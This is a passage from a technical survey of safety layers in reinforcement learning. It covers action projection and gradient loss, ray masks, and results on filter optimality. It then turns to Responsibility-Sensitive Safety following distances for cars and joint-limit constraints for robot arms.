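For $w = 1$, the penalty is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for a proposal of 0.5 and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for a proposal of 0.9. The slope of the penalty is $2(a - 0.4)$, so it pushes the actor down more strongly at 0.9 than at 0.5. A constant penalty would be the same for both proposals, so the agent would have to find the safe range through exploration.

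Exploration sometimes solves the problem without a penalty. If the policy draws its speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of its proposals are below the safe limit of 0.4, and their better results can lower the mean. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, only about three proposals in ten million are below the limit.

### The direction that disappears

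When an action has several components, projection removes only part of the learning signal. For a single active constraint, the safety layer's closed formula was

$$a^* = \mu - g\,\frac{\bar c + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g},$$

where $\mu$ is the proposal, $g$ the sensitivity, $\bar c$ the current signal and $C$ its limit. To find out how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal, we differentiate with respect to $\mu$:

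$$J = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}.$$

For the earlier sensitivity of $g = (0.1, 0.05)$, this gives

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{0.0125}\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.005 \\ 0.005 & 0.0025 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is −2 times the first, so the matrix has rank one. It maps any vector parallel to $g$ to zero and leaves vectors parallel to $(1, -2)$ unchanged. In the action space, $g$ is perpendicular to the constraint boundary and $(1, -2)$ is parallel to it.

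The earlier example had a proposal of $(1, 0.5)$ and an executed action of $(0.4, 0.2)$. A proposal of $(0.6, 0.3)$ leads to the same executed action, because the two proposals differ by a multiple of $g$. Suppose the critic finds that the executed action should move in the direction $(-2, -1)$, further into the safe set. The signal that reaches the actor is

$$J\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

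so the actor doesn't change. If the critic instead recommends $(-1, 0)$, the actor receives $(-0.2, 0.4)$. It lowers the first component a little and raises the second, which moves the executed action along the edge.

Each additional active constraint removes another direction from the signal if it is independent of the others. In the corner where the limits were $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.3$, every proposal above both limits becomes $(0.4, 0.3)$, so the matrix is zero. When the action has only one component, as for the cart, a single active constraint removes the whole signal.

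### The layer as part of the environment or of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of connecting a projection to the learning algorithm. If the projection is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays unchanged. When the policy outputs 0.9, for example, the program treats everything that follows as the environment's response to 0.9. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic learns only about executed actions, and the program passes the learning signal back through the matrix $J$. The critic's target must then also use the corrected next action, because the critic has no data on unsafe actions.

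The best achievable return is the same in both cases, because policies that act through the layer execute only safe actions and can reproduce any safe policy, for instance by proposing its actions directly.

For some algorithms, the whole course of learning is also the same. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) draws actions from a probability distribution and learns only the value of each state. It evaluates an action by comparing the rewards that followed with that value. Neither the rewards nor the state values depend on whether the designer treats the correction as part of the policy, and both versions adjust the probability of the *proposed* action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the two versions make identical updates.

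The versions differ for algorithms like DDPG, whose actor follows the slope of a critic. If both critics were perfect, the chain rule would give the actor the same signal in both versions, with the same direction missing. In the policy version, the program calculates $J$ exactly, so that direction is always missing. In the environment version, the critic has to learn from data that the value is flat outside the safe set. Its errors leave some slope there, which Markgraf and colleagues argue can help the actor move. That slope may also point the wrong way.

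### Restoring the signal

A penalty in the reward doesn't fix the policy version, because the critic's signal still passes through $J$. One remedy is to add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the actor's training objective. This term pulls a proposed action towards the edge of the safe set but no further, and it doesn't account for later steps.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the *penalty critic*, which estimates the total future penalty of a proposal. When the cart is 0.3 m from the wall, proposals of 0.3 m/s and 0.4 m/s both need no correction. But 0.4 m/s takes the cart to 0.1 m from the wall, where every forward command needs a correction, while 0.3 m/s takes it to 0.15 m, where speeds up to 0.1 m/s need none. If the policy tends to drive forwards, the penalty critic will estimate a lower penalty for 0.3 m/s. The penalty critic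 can therefore move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

The researchers tested the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and evaluated each policy on ten random seeds. They used A2C and TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics. The table gives the average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2.

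| Task | Layer in environment | The same, with reward penalty | Layer in policy | The same, with distance term | The same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it did at least as well on every task as the environment version with a penalty, according to the paper's statistical tests. The penalty critic did better than the distance term on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where good actions often lie inside the safe set. In the navigation task, an obstacle is always between the start and the goal, so the best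 safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set, and the simpler distance term is enough. The comparison with the unmodified versions somewhat favours the remedies, because their weights were chosen as the best of four after the tests.

Penalizing corrections improved the return on the quadrotor but lowered it in the building and navigation tasks. On the quadrotor, the unmodified environment version needed about 194 corrections per episode. A penalty weight of 2 reduced this to 46 and improved the return. In the building, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated corrections but lowered the return to −23.1 and −20.9. The agent had apparently learned to stay further from the limits than the task required. In the navigation task, a weight of 2 increased corrections from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return to −48.1.

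A2C was even more sensitive to the weight. On the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved the return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. The distance term gave returns of about −7 to −8 with every weight. On the navigation task, every remedy lowered the return. As the theory predicts, the two unmodified versions gave identical results on all tasks.

Training also took 3 to 12 times as long when the layer was part of the policy, because the program had to differentiate the solution of an optimisation problem at every update. This step took longest for the quadrotor and the building. A layer with a single linear constraint would avoid most of the extra time because the formula for $J$ is simple. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unmodified environment version a strong baseline, especially when it is hard to find a suitable penalty weight.

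### Mappings that keep proposals distinct

The lost direction matters even more when the algorithm calculates its learning signal from a model instead of estimating it by sampling. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses a *differentiable simulator*, which can calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. The paper's main algorithm, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), passes this signal back through the simulated physics and the safety layer.

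They compare projection with the *ray mask*, which moves every action towards the centre $c$ of the safe set. Let $\ell$ be the distance from the centre to the proposal. In the same direction, let $\ell_s$ be the distance to the edge of the safe set and $\ell_A$ the distance to the end of the full range. The linear version places the executed action at a distance of

$$\ell_s \cdot \frac{\ell}{\ell_A}$$

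from the centre. The hyperbolic version, which Walter and colleagues introduced, uses

$$\ell_s \cdot \frac{\tanh(\ell/\ell_s)}{\tanh(\ell_A/\ell_s)},$$

which changes safe actions much less and moves unsafe ones close to the edge. For the cart at 0.3 m, the centre of the safe range is −0.3 m/s. In the forward direction, $\ell_s = 0.7$ and $\ell_A = 1.3$. The table gives the executed speed and, in brackets, how much it changes per unit change in the proposal.

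| Proposed speed | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1) | −0.14 (0.54) | 0.00 (0.88) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 (0) | 0.13 (0.54) | 0.30 (0.35) |
| 0.9 | 0.40 (0) | 0.35 (0.54) | 0.39 (0.13) |

Both ray masks keep 0.5 and 0.9 distinct, so the signal never disappears completely. Walter and colleagues prove that the derivative matrix has full rank wherever it exists, apart from a tiny region around the centre. However, the linear mask turns a command to stop into slow reversing, though a policy can compensate by proposing a higher speed.

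On a quadrotor task, SHAC reached an average return of −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the linear ray mask and −333 with projection. With a distance penalty added, projection matched training without a safeguard. The hyperbolic mask with the same penalty gave the best result on this task, and all ten of its runs converged on each of the three tasks. On the pendulum, two of ten runs with projection got stuck because the pendulum's action has only one component. One run also got stuck without a safeguard, so the difference may be due to chance.

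No mapping was best for every algorithm. On the building task, SHAC did far better with the linear ray mask than with projection, but PPO did far worse, with an average return of about −339,000 with the mask and −2,300 with projection. Projection made training four to five times slower, and the linear mask took about twice as long to compute as projection. The average returns leave out runs that got stuck, so they overstate the performance of any method that often fails to converge.

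### When a filter costs no final performance

The problems so far concern how well an algorithm learns when a safety layer corrects its actions. Oh and colleagues ask whether the layer also limits how good the final policy can be, and prove that it doesn't if the layer is permissive enough.

1. Any policy that acts through the filter executes only safe actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy.
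2. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions. The filter leaves them unchanged, so this policy earns exactly as much with the filter as without it.

The highest return with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. If learning produces a policy whose return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, then the filtered policy satisfies

$$V^{\text{filtered}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

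from every state $s$ in the safe set. It doesn't matter which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, so the theorem covers both projection and replacement.

The theorem rests on several premises.

- The filter must be *perfect*. It must block every action that could take the system out of the largest control invariant set, and no others.
- Every training episode must start inside that set.
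- The dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time. This excludes filters that become less cautious as they learn.
- Rewards must be bounded, and the learning algorithm must be one that converges on ordinary problems of this kind.
- The same filter must remain in place when the policy is used.

The second half of the argument fails if the filter is too cautious. If the cart's layer kept it 0.25 m from the wall, the cart could never reach its mark at 0.2 m, and it would lose at least 0.05 in reward at every step. With the true limit of 0.1 m, the layer causes no such loss. Every safe action must remain available through some proposal. The ray masks are not perfect filters, because they change safe actions, but they can still produce every action in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies to them.

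Oh and colleagues tested the result on the two Safety Gymnasium tasks with the simulated car, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that samples actions from a learned distribution. They trained for 100,000 steps on the task with a goal among pillars and 150,000 on the circle task. On the goal task, agents with a filter reached about the same return as the unfiltered agent. On the circle task, the agent whose filter simulated each proposed action learned faster and reached a higher final return. The researchers suggest that an unfiltered car driving fast near the circle often hits the walls, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. CPO, which limits only the expected total cost, learned much more slowly on both tasks. When trained to convergence, it caught up on the goal task but stayed below the best filtered agent on the circle task.

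These results support the practical claim more than the theorem. With over 40 observed variables, nobody could compute a perfect filter for these tasks, so the experiments used learned approximations. The filters may have blocked some safe actions, but the agents did well without them. Two tasks with one robot are too few to show how often that will be true elsewhere. The comparison of learning speed also leaves out the experience needed to train the fallback controller.

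### Why learning can still be slow or fail

Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns the best policy, while action aliasing affects whether an algorithm finds it. In the cart example, the best policy drives straight to the mark without any correction from the layer. An actor that starts at 0.9 m/s and follows a perfectly flat critic will never reach this policy. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the algorithm converges. Markgraf and colleagues point out that learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in continuous problems.

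The same algorithm can do well with one layer and badly with another. SAC worked well in Oh and colleagues' car tasks, but in Walter and colleagues' pendulum task its return was −14 without a safeguard and −1,083 with projection. With projection, SAC came close to the best return early on, but then its critic diverged. On the same pendulum, PPO's return was −596 without a safeguard and −10 with projection. The studies used different tasks and layers, so they don't isolate a single cause.

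A filter seems most helpful when unsafe exploration would waste many episodes and good behaviour lies well inside the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that protected agents started with higher rewards and learned at least as fast as unprotected ones, perhaps because they had fewer actions to explore. They also note that an unprotected agent may learn more about the dynamics from its unsafe actions. Oh and colleagues leave the effect of a filter on learning speed to future work.

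### Removing the layer after training

A policy that performs perfectly with its layer can still crash without it. Suppose the cart's mark were 0.05 m from the wall, inside the forbidden strip. When the cart was 0.3 m from the wall, the best safe speed would be 0.4 m/s. Proposals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 m/s would all be optimal because the layer would reduce the last two to 0.4, so the reward would give the agent no reason to prefer the safe proposal. Without the layer, 0.5 would take the cart into the strip and 0.9 would take it into the wall.

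Removing a ray mask is riskier still, because even a policy that behaves well relies on it at every step. With the linear mask, the policy has to propose about 0.63 m/s at 0.3 m for the cart to move at 0.2 m/s and stop at its usual point. If an engineer switches off the mask, the cart moves at the proposed speed and hits the wall.

The number of corrections gives some indication of how much a policy depends on its layer. Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor policy needed 194 corrections per episode, so it was clearly unfit to fly without the layer. Their building policies trained with larger penalties needed none in the tests, so removing the layer would probably have changed little there. But the penalty doesn't guarantee safe actions in states that the tests didn't reach. An engineer who has to remove the layer should first run the policy without it in simulation, including from unusual starting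 states, and count the violations.

Walter and colleagues warn that if a layer is added only after training, the agent may have come to rely on unsafe states or actions. A robot might learn a shortcut through a gap narrower than its safety limit allows. With the layer switched on, it would drive up to the gap and stop, because it never learned the longer way round.

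## Driving: distance, speed and other road users

A driving agent usually has two continuous commands, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. Its safety layer has to limit at least four quantities at every step: the gap to other vehicles, the speed, the acceleration and the position in the lane. Speed and acceleration depend on the car alone, so the layer can check them almost directly. Lane position depends on steering and speed together. A car heading 3° off the direction of its lane at 20 m/s drifts sideways at about 1 m/s, so it crosses a line 0.6 m from its side in about 0.6 s.

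The gap between two cars also depends on how the other driver behaves. Zhao and colleagues' survey of state-wise methods uses collision avoidance for cars as an example of a per-step constraint, because whether two cars touch depends only on where they are at that moment. But the agent has to choose its action before it knows what the other driver will do.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) shows how to turn distances into a cost. The framework calculates one risk from the distance to other vehicles and another from the distance to the road edge. Each risk is 0 at a distance of 3 or more (presumably in metres), 0.5 at a distance of 2, and 1 at a distance of 1 or less. Unlike the yes-or-no cost in SafeRL-Kit, this cost rises before contact. But because the thresholds are fixed, the risk at a distance of 3 is 0 at any speed.

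### No action is safe against every driver

Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. No action it takes can rule out one of them hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that absolute safety is impossible, since a car could avoid all such situations only by staying in the car park.

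An alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), makes assumptions about the worst that other drivers can reasonably be expected to do. It is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others. RSS expresses five rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. A car that follows these rules should never cause an accident, but it may still be in one that others cause.

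### The minimum following distance

Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at its assumed maximum, $B$, and stops after

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and may still be accelerating at up to $A$ during that time. It covers

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}A\rho^2$$

and reaches a speed of $v_r + A\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b$, which takes another

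$$\frac{(v_r + A\rho)^2}{2b}.$$

If the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The initial gap therefore has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}A\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + A\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right).$$

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m. The minimum distance is

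$$10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m},$$

or about two seconds of driving. With the same assumptions, it is 14.1 m at 10 m/s and 79.1 m at 30 m/s.

### From a distance to a limit on acceleration

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous when the gap is below this minimum. For the first 0.5 s of a dangerous situation, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². After that, until the situation is no longer dangerous, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, or stay stopped once it has stopped. They prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car stays within the assumptions.

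This rule switches abruptly from free driving to firm braking. A safety layer for continuous commands can get a gradual limit from the same formula by replacing the assumed acceleration $A$ with the acceleration $a$ that the agent proposes for the next half second. For two cars at 20 m/s, an acceleration is safe if

$$35 + 2.625\,a + 0.031\,a^2 \le d,$$

where $d$ is the current gap in metres.

| Gap | Highest safe acceleration for the next 0.5 s |
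|---|---|
| 40.4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 38 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0 |
| 30 m | −2.0 m/s² |
| 25 m | −4 m/s² |

Below 25 m, even immediate braking at 4 m/s² might not prevent a collision. If the agent proposes 1.5 m/s² at 38 m, the layer lowers it to 1.1 m/s².

When several cars are nearby, the layer can calculate a limit for each one and apply the lowest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. If it did, one rule could require acceleration while another required braking, and the layer would have to consider all the cars together.

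### How the assumed values change the limit

Nobody can measure how hard the car in front can brake, so the layer has to assume a value, and the highest safe acceleration depends on it. With a gap of 30 m and both cars at 20 m/s, the rear car can safely accelerate at up to about 1.2 m/s² if the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s². If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car must already be braking at 2 m/s², and if the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car must brake at 4 m/s².

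The next table changes one assumption at a time from the original example.

| Assumption | Minimum distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 35.0 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Braking ahead of 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

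The rear car's brakes matter most in this example, and an engineer can test them. On a wet road that halved both cars' braking, the minimum distance would rise to 70.5 m.

If the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the gap is 40.4 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car needs 5 m more room than it has and hits the front car at about 6 m/s. Assuming the car ahead can stop instantly would prevent this, but a lane of 4.5 m cars travelling at 20 m/s could then carry only about 1,000 an hour instead of 1,600.

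Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. That seems sensible, because a manufacturer that assumed gentler braking ahead could let its cars drive closer together and advertise shorter journeys. But one fixed set of values may not be enough. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real driving in which values that match average human behaviour may be too lenient in bad conditions and needlessly strict in good ones. It also cites work showing that RSS can remain safe when its values adapt to changing conditions.

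### Oncoming cars and sideways movement

When two cars drive towards each other, both have to stop, so the formula adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side of the road is expected to brake harder. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its correct lane brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need a gap of about 46 m.

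RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. It measures both this and the lengthwise distance relative to the lane, so a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so cars in neighbouring lanes can drive side by side. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), the proper sideways response is to slow the sideways movement until it stops. Suppose two cars drift towards each other at 0.3 m/s each, may speed up their drift at 0.2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, and then slow it at 0.8 m/s². Each moves 0.275 m before it stops drifting, so they need at least 0.55 m between them.

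*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the safety and optimality of the lengthwise part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The researchers translated the verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model. The proof rules out errors in the algebra, but it can't show that real drivers brake within the assumed limits.

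### Car following with a learned model, 2019

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) built an early safety layer that worked throughout training while learning about other drivers. In their simulation, five cars drove in a line along a straight road, and the agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The agent earned reward for saving fuel and lost some whenever the gap in front or behind was 3 m or less. The safety layer enforced a hard minimum gap of 2 m.

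The layer combined a control barrier function with a Gaussian process, which estimated the error in the built-in model of the cars' motion. This model was deliberately inaccurate, with no drag on the agent's own car and an incorrect description of the neighbouring drivers. The usual barrier condition had to hold at every step even if the Gaussian process was wrong by up to a chosen number of standard deviations, such as two for about 95% confidence.

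To see how uncertainty about the car ahead becomes a limit on acceleration, take an illustrative barrier function,

$$h = \text{gap} - 2 - 2 \times \text{closing speed}.$$

With a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, $h$ is 6. In a step of 0.1 s the gap shrinks to about 11.8 m, and an acceleration of $a$ raises the closing speed to $2 + 0.1a$. If $h$ may lose 5% of its value per step, the condition is

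$$5.8 - 0.2\,a \ge 5.7,$$

so the car may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². Now suppose the next closing speed is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. Two standard deviations lower the left-hand side by $2 \times 2 \times 0.05 = 0.2$, and the car has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. As the Gaussian process learns how the driver ahead behaves, the standard deviation shrinks and the layer becomes less cautious.

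Cheng and colleagues also used the corrections to guide learning. A second neural network learned to reproduce all earlier corrections, and the program added its output to the policy's command before the safety layer checked it. If the policy proposed 1 m/s² and the layer corrected it to −0.5, the network would learn to add −1.5 in similar states, so the next round of learning would start from the safe action. In a separate pendulum test, the layer no longer had to correct anything by the end of training.

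They tried the layer with two learning algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and DDPG. With the layer, neither broke the 2 m limit at any point in training, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster and reached a higher reward with the layer, although some runs without it did equally well in the end. DDPG stayed safe with the layer but never learned to drive efficiently. The reward measured fuel use and spacing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long journeys would take.

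The simulated traffic was much easier to handle than real traffic because nobody changed lanes and the controlled car received the exact position, speed and acceleration of every other car by radio. With the braking values from the RSS example, a 2 m gap is a safe following distance only below about 2 m/s. The layer kept the simulated cars apart because their drivers behaved predictably enough, but allowing for a sudden emergency stop is a much stricter requirement.

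Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a valid safe set, which is difficult to find. Their barrier functions were linear in the state, so they couldn't include a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed. When no command met the barrier condition, a slack variable allowed the smallest possible violation. A car that has to keep its distance from the cars ahead and behind could easily have no such command if the driver in front brakes while the driver behind accelerates.

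### Checking a whole manoeuvre, 2020

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), Shao and colleagues checked short trajectories instead of single commands. The agent chooses the parameters of a manoeuvre, such as a target speed and a sideways shift, and a conventional controller steers the car along the resulting path. The parameters can take any value in a range, so the action is still continuous.

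Before training, the program computes a reachable set for the whole range of manoeuvres. The set contains every place the car's body could be, allowing for the controller's error in following the path. During driving, the program selects the part of the set for the manoeuvre the agent chose and checks whether it touches an obstacle. If it does, the program looks for other parameters that pass the check. Each manoeuvre ends with the car at rest, so if the search fails, the car can finish the last manoeuvre that passed and stop.

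Suppose an obstacle reaches 1 m to the left of the car's centre line, the car is 2 m wide, and the controller keeps it within 0.3 m of the planned path. The car must then move left by at least

$$1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 \text{ m}.$$

If the agent chooses 2 m, the safeguard raises this to at least 2.3 m if the road is wide enough. If the tracking error grows to 0.5 m at a higher speed, the car needs 2.5 m. The agent can therefore make a narrow gap passable by choosing a lower speed.

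The safeguard works both during and after training. Its guarantee requires a known model of the car and bounds on that model's errors. All the obstacles in the simulated driving experiment were stationary, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform around other drivers. A moving car would add a second uncertain region.

Wang and Althoff's safety layer for automated vehicles predicts the space that other vehicles could occupy and checks the agent's intended trajectory against it. It also keeps a fail-safe trajectory that leads to a state from which the car can remain safe. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a simpler design that replaces an action during training if the predicted states of the surrounding vehicles lead to a collision. Such a prediction can miss a driver who brakes unexpectedly.

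### A filter for dense traffic, 2026

Many barrier functions account for only the next step, which in dense traffic can leave a car with no acceptable command. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) addresses this problem for groups of cars that share one learned policy. Each car controls its acceleration and steering rate, and must keep a minimum clearance from both lane edges and from every other car.

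Their filter judges each command by what would happen if all the cars then braked to a standstill along their routes.

1. Every car broadcasts its position, heading, speed, steering angle and planned route.
2. The policy proposes a speed and a steering angle, and the program converts them into an acceleration and a steering rate within the car's limits.
3. The filter predicts the braking paths that would follow this command and finds the smallest clearance along them.
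4. If that clearance would shrink too fast, the filter changes the command by as little as possible.

Full braking always remains a safe command, because the smallest clearance on the rest of a checked path can't be lower than the smallest clearance on the whole path. Model predictive shielding uses a similar plan but switches to full braking when a command fails the check, whereas this filter may only have to slow the car slightly.

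Each car also has to choose its command without knowing exactly what its neighbours will choose at the same moment. If the clearance between two cars may shrink by 20 cm in a step, allowing each car 10 cm may not keep them within that limit, because their movements interact during the step. Xu and colleagues derived a way of dividing the condition between the cars that remains valid over a whole time step, so the cars don't need a central computer.

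The filter also uses the cars' true rectangular shape, whereas many earlier methods enclose each vehicle in a circle. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, that circle would be 4.8 m across, wider than many lanes, so the car would appear to break the lane limit even when driving straight.

The researchers used the method at three stages. In pre-training it was only part of the reward, so it couldn't prevent collisions. It then filtered the finished policy's commands, and it stayed on while the policy was fine-tuned on unfamiliar maps. On simulated maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented every collision that unsafe policies would have caused, and its guarantee held at every step. There were also no collisions during fine-tuning. Vehicles using the comparison filters collided, lost the guarantee or had to brake fully far more often.

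They also used recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles that covered 115 km at a roundabout. The median travel time with the filtered policies was 14% shorter than that of the human drivers, and there were no collisions. The shorter travel time is encouraging because a filter could have avoided collisions by making everyone wait. However, part of the gain may come from communication, because the human drivers had to guess where the others were going. The guarantee assumes that every automated vehicle cooperates, sends its data reliably and without delay, and moves exactly as the model predicts. These assumptions don't hold for pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary cars.

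### Filters added to a finished policy

An earlier filter from the same group dealt only with road boundaries. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies it to a driving policy whose training had stopped too early. In four simulated scenarios with five runs each, the policy alone hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times. With the filter, there were no collisions. The filter had a detailed map of the boundary and an accurate model of the car, and it didn't have to predict the behavior of other road users.

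Looking ahead does not always keep a car within its limits. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a filter for an electric car tests several steering rates in a short simulation and applies the acceptable one closest to the policy's choice. In 30 ordinary test runs, the filter made almost no difference. The car's typical distance from its path was 0.386 m with the filter and 0.387 m without it. When the car started up to 4.2 m from its path, the filter intervened often, but the car still left its permitted corridor in some cases. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable from such extreme starts. The paper describes the filter as a practical aid, not a formal guarantee of safety.

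### From simulated kilometres to roads

Even if the assumptions held, 115 km without a collision would be very little evidence of safety. If each kilometre counted as an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as one collision every 38 km. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a system would have to drive about 30 million miles to show that it was as safe, and 30 billion miles to show that it was a thousand times safer. The count would have to start again after a change to the software.

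Simulation can supply the miles, but someone has to show that the simulated drivers react like real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is as hard as validating the driving policy, because a simulator that is accurate for one policy may be inaccurate for another. For example, a new policy might very occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, the crash won't occur in simulation. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy at every update and may produce movements that no human driver would make.

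Tests with real vehicles also have to make learning errors survivable. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) describes a small racing car that learned on board while driving on a physical track. Its safety filter limits the angle between the car's heading and the planned path. If the angle is too large, the filter ends the run instead of searching for a better steering command. This gives the car's control software more time to take over before the car reaches the barriers.

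The permitted angle grows by a fixed amount after every completed lap and shrinks by the same amount after the car crosses the track boundary. With a starting angle of 30° and a change of 1°, five clean laps followed by one violation would leave it at 34°. The car therefore has to stay close to the planned path at first and gets more freedom as it improves. But the limit tightens only after the car has left the track, which is acceptable because there is a run-off area between the track and the barriers.

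## Robotic manipulation: joint limits, contact and people nearby

A robot arm usually has six or seven continuous commands, one for each joint. Each joint has a limited range of angles, a top speed and a maximum torque. The arm also has to keep clear of the table, obstacles and its own links, and it must not press too hard on anything it touches.

Several of these limits are often active at once. An arm that reaches into the corner of a box may have its gripper close to two walls while its wrist is near the end of its range. A joint's speed limit applies only to that joint, but the distance from the gripper to the wall depends on all the joints. The safety layer therefore has to find one command for the whole arm that satisfies every limit.

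### Limits that conflict

Let $x$ be the change in a joint's angle over the next time step of length $T$. If the joint has a top speed of 3 rad/s and $T$ is 0.1 s, $x$ can be at most 0.3 rad, or about 17°. If the joint is 0.05 rad from its end stop, $x$ can be at most 0.05 rad.

The torque limit requires a model of the arm. For a single joint, the torque is roughly

$$\tau = I\left(\frac{x}{T^2} - \frac{\omega}{T}\right) + \tau_0,$$

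where $I$ is the inertia, $\omega$ the current speed and $\tau_0$ the torque that gravity and other forces require. Suppose the inertia is 5 kg m², the joint is turning at 2 rad/s towards its end stop, $\tau_0$ is zero and the torque may not exceed 50 N m in either direction. Then $x$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 rad. The end stop allows only 0.05 rad, so no command meets both limits. Like the car in front of the wall, the joint should have started braking earlier.

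### OptLayer: one quadratic program for the whole arm

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) put such limits around a neural network that controlled an industrial arm with six joints. At every step, the layer solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the network's that meets all the constraints. Thirty-six constraints set upper and lower limits on the angle, speed and torque of each joint, and the software generates them from the manufacturer's description of the robot. Another 20 prevent collisions, and the researchers specified by hand which distances these monitor.

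A collision constraint switches on when a distance $d$ falls below a threshold $d_M$. It then requires

$$\dot d \ge -\xi\,\frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m},$$

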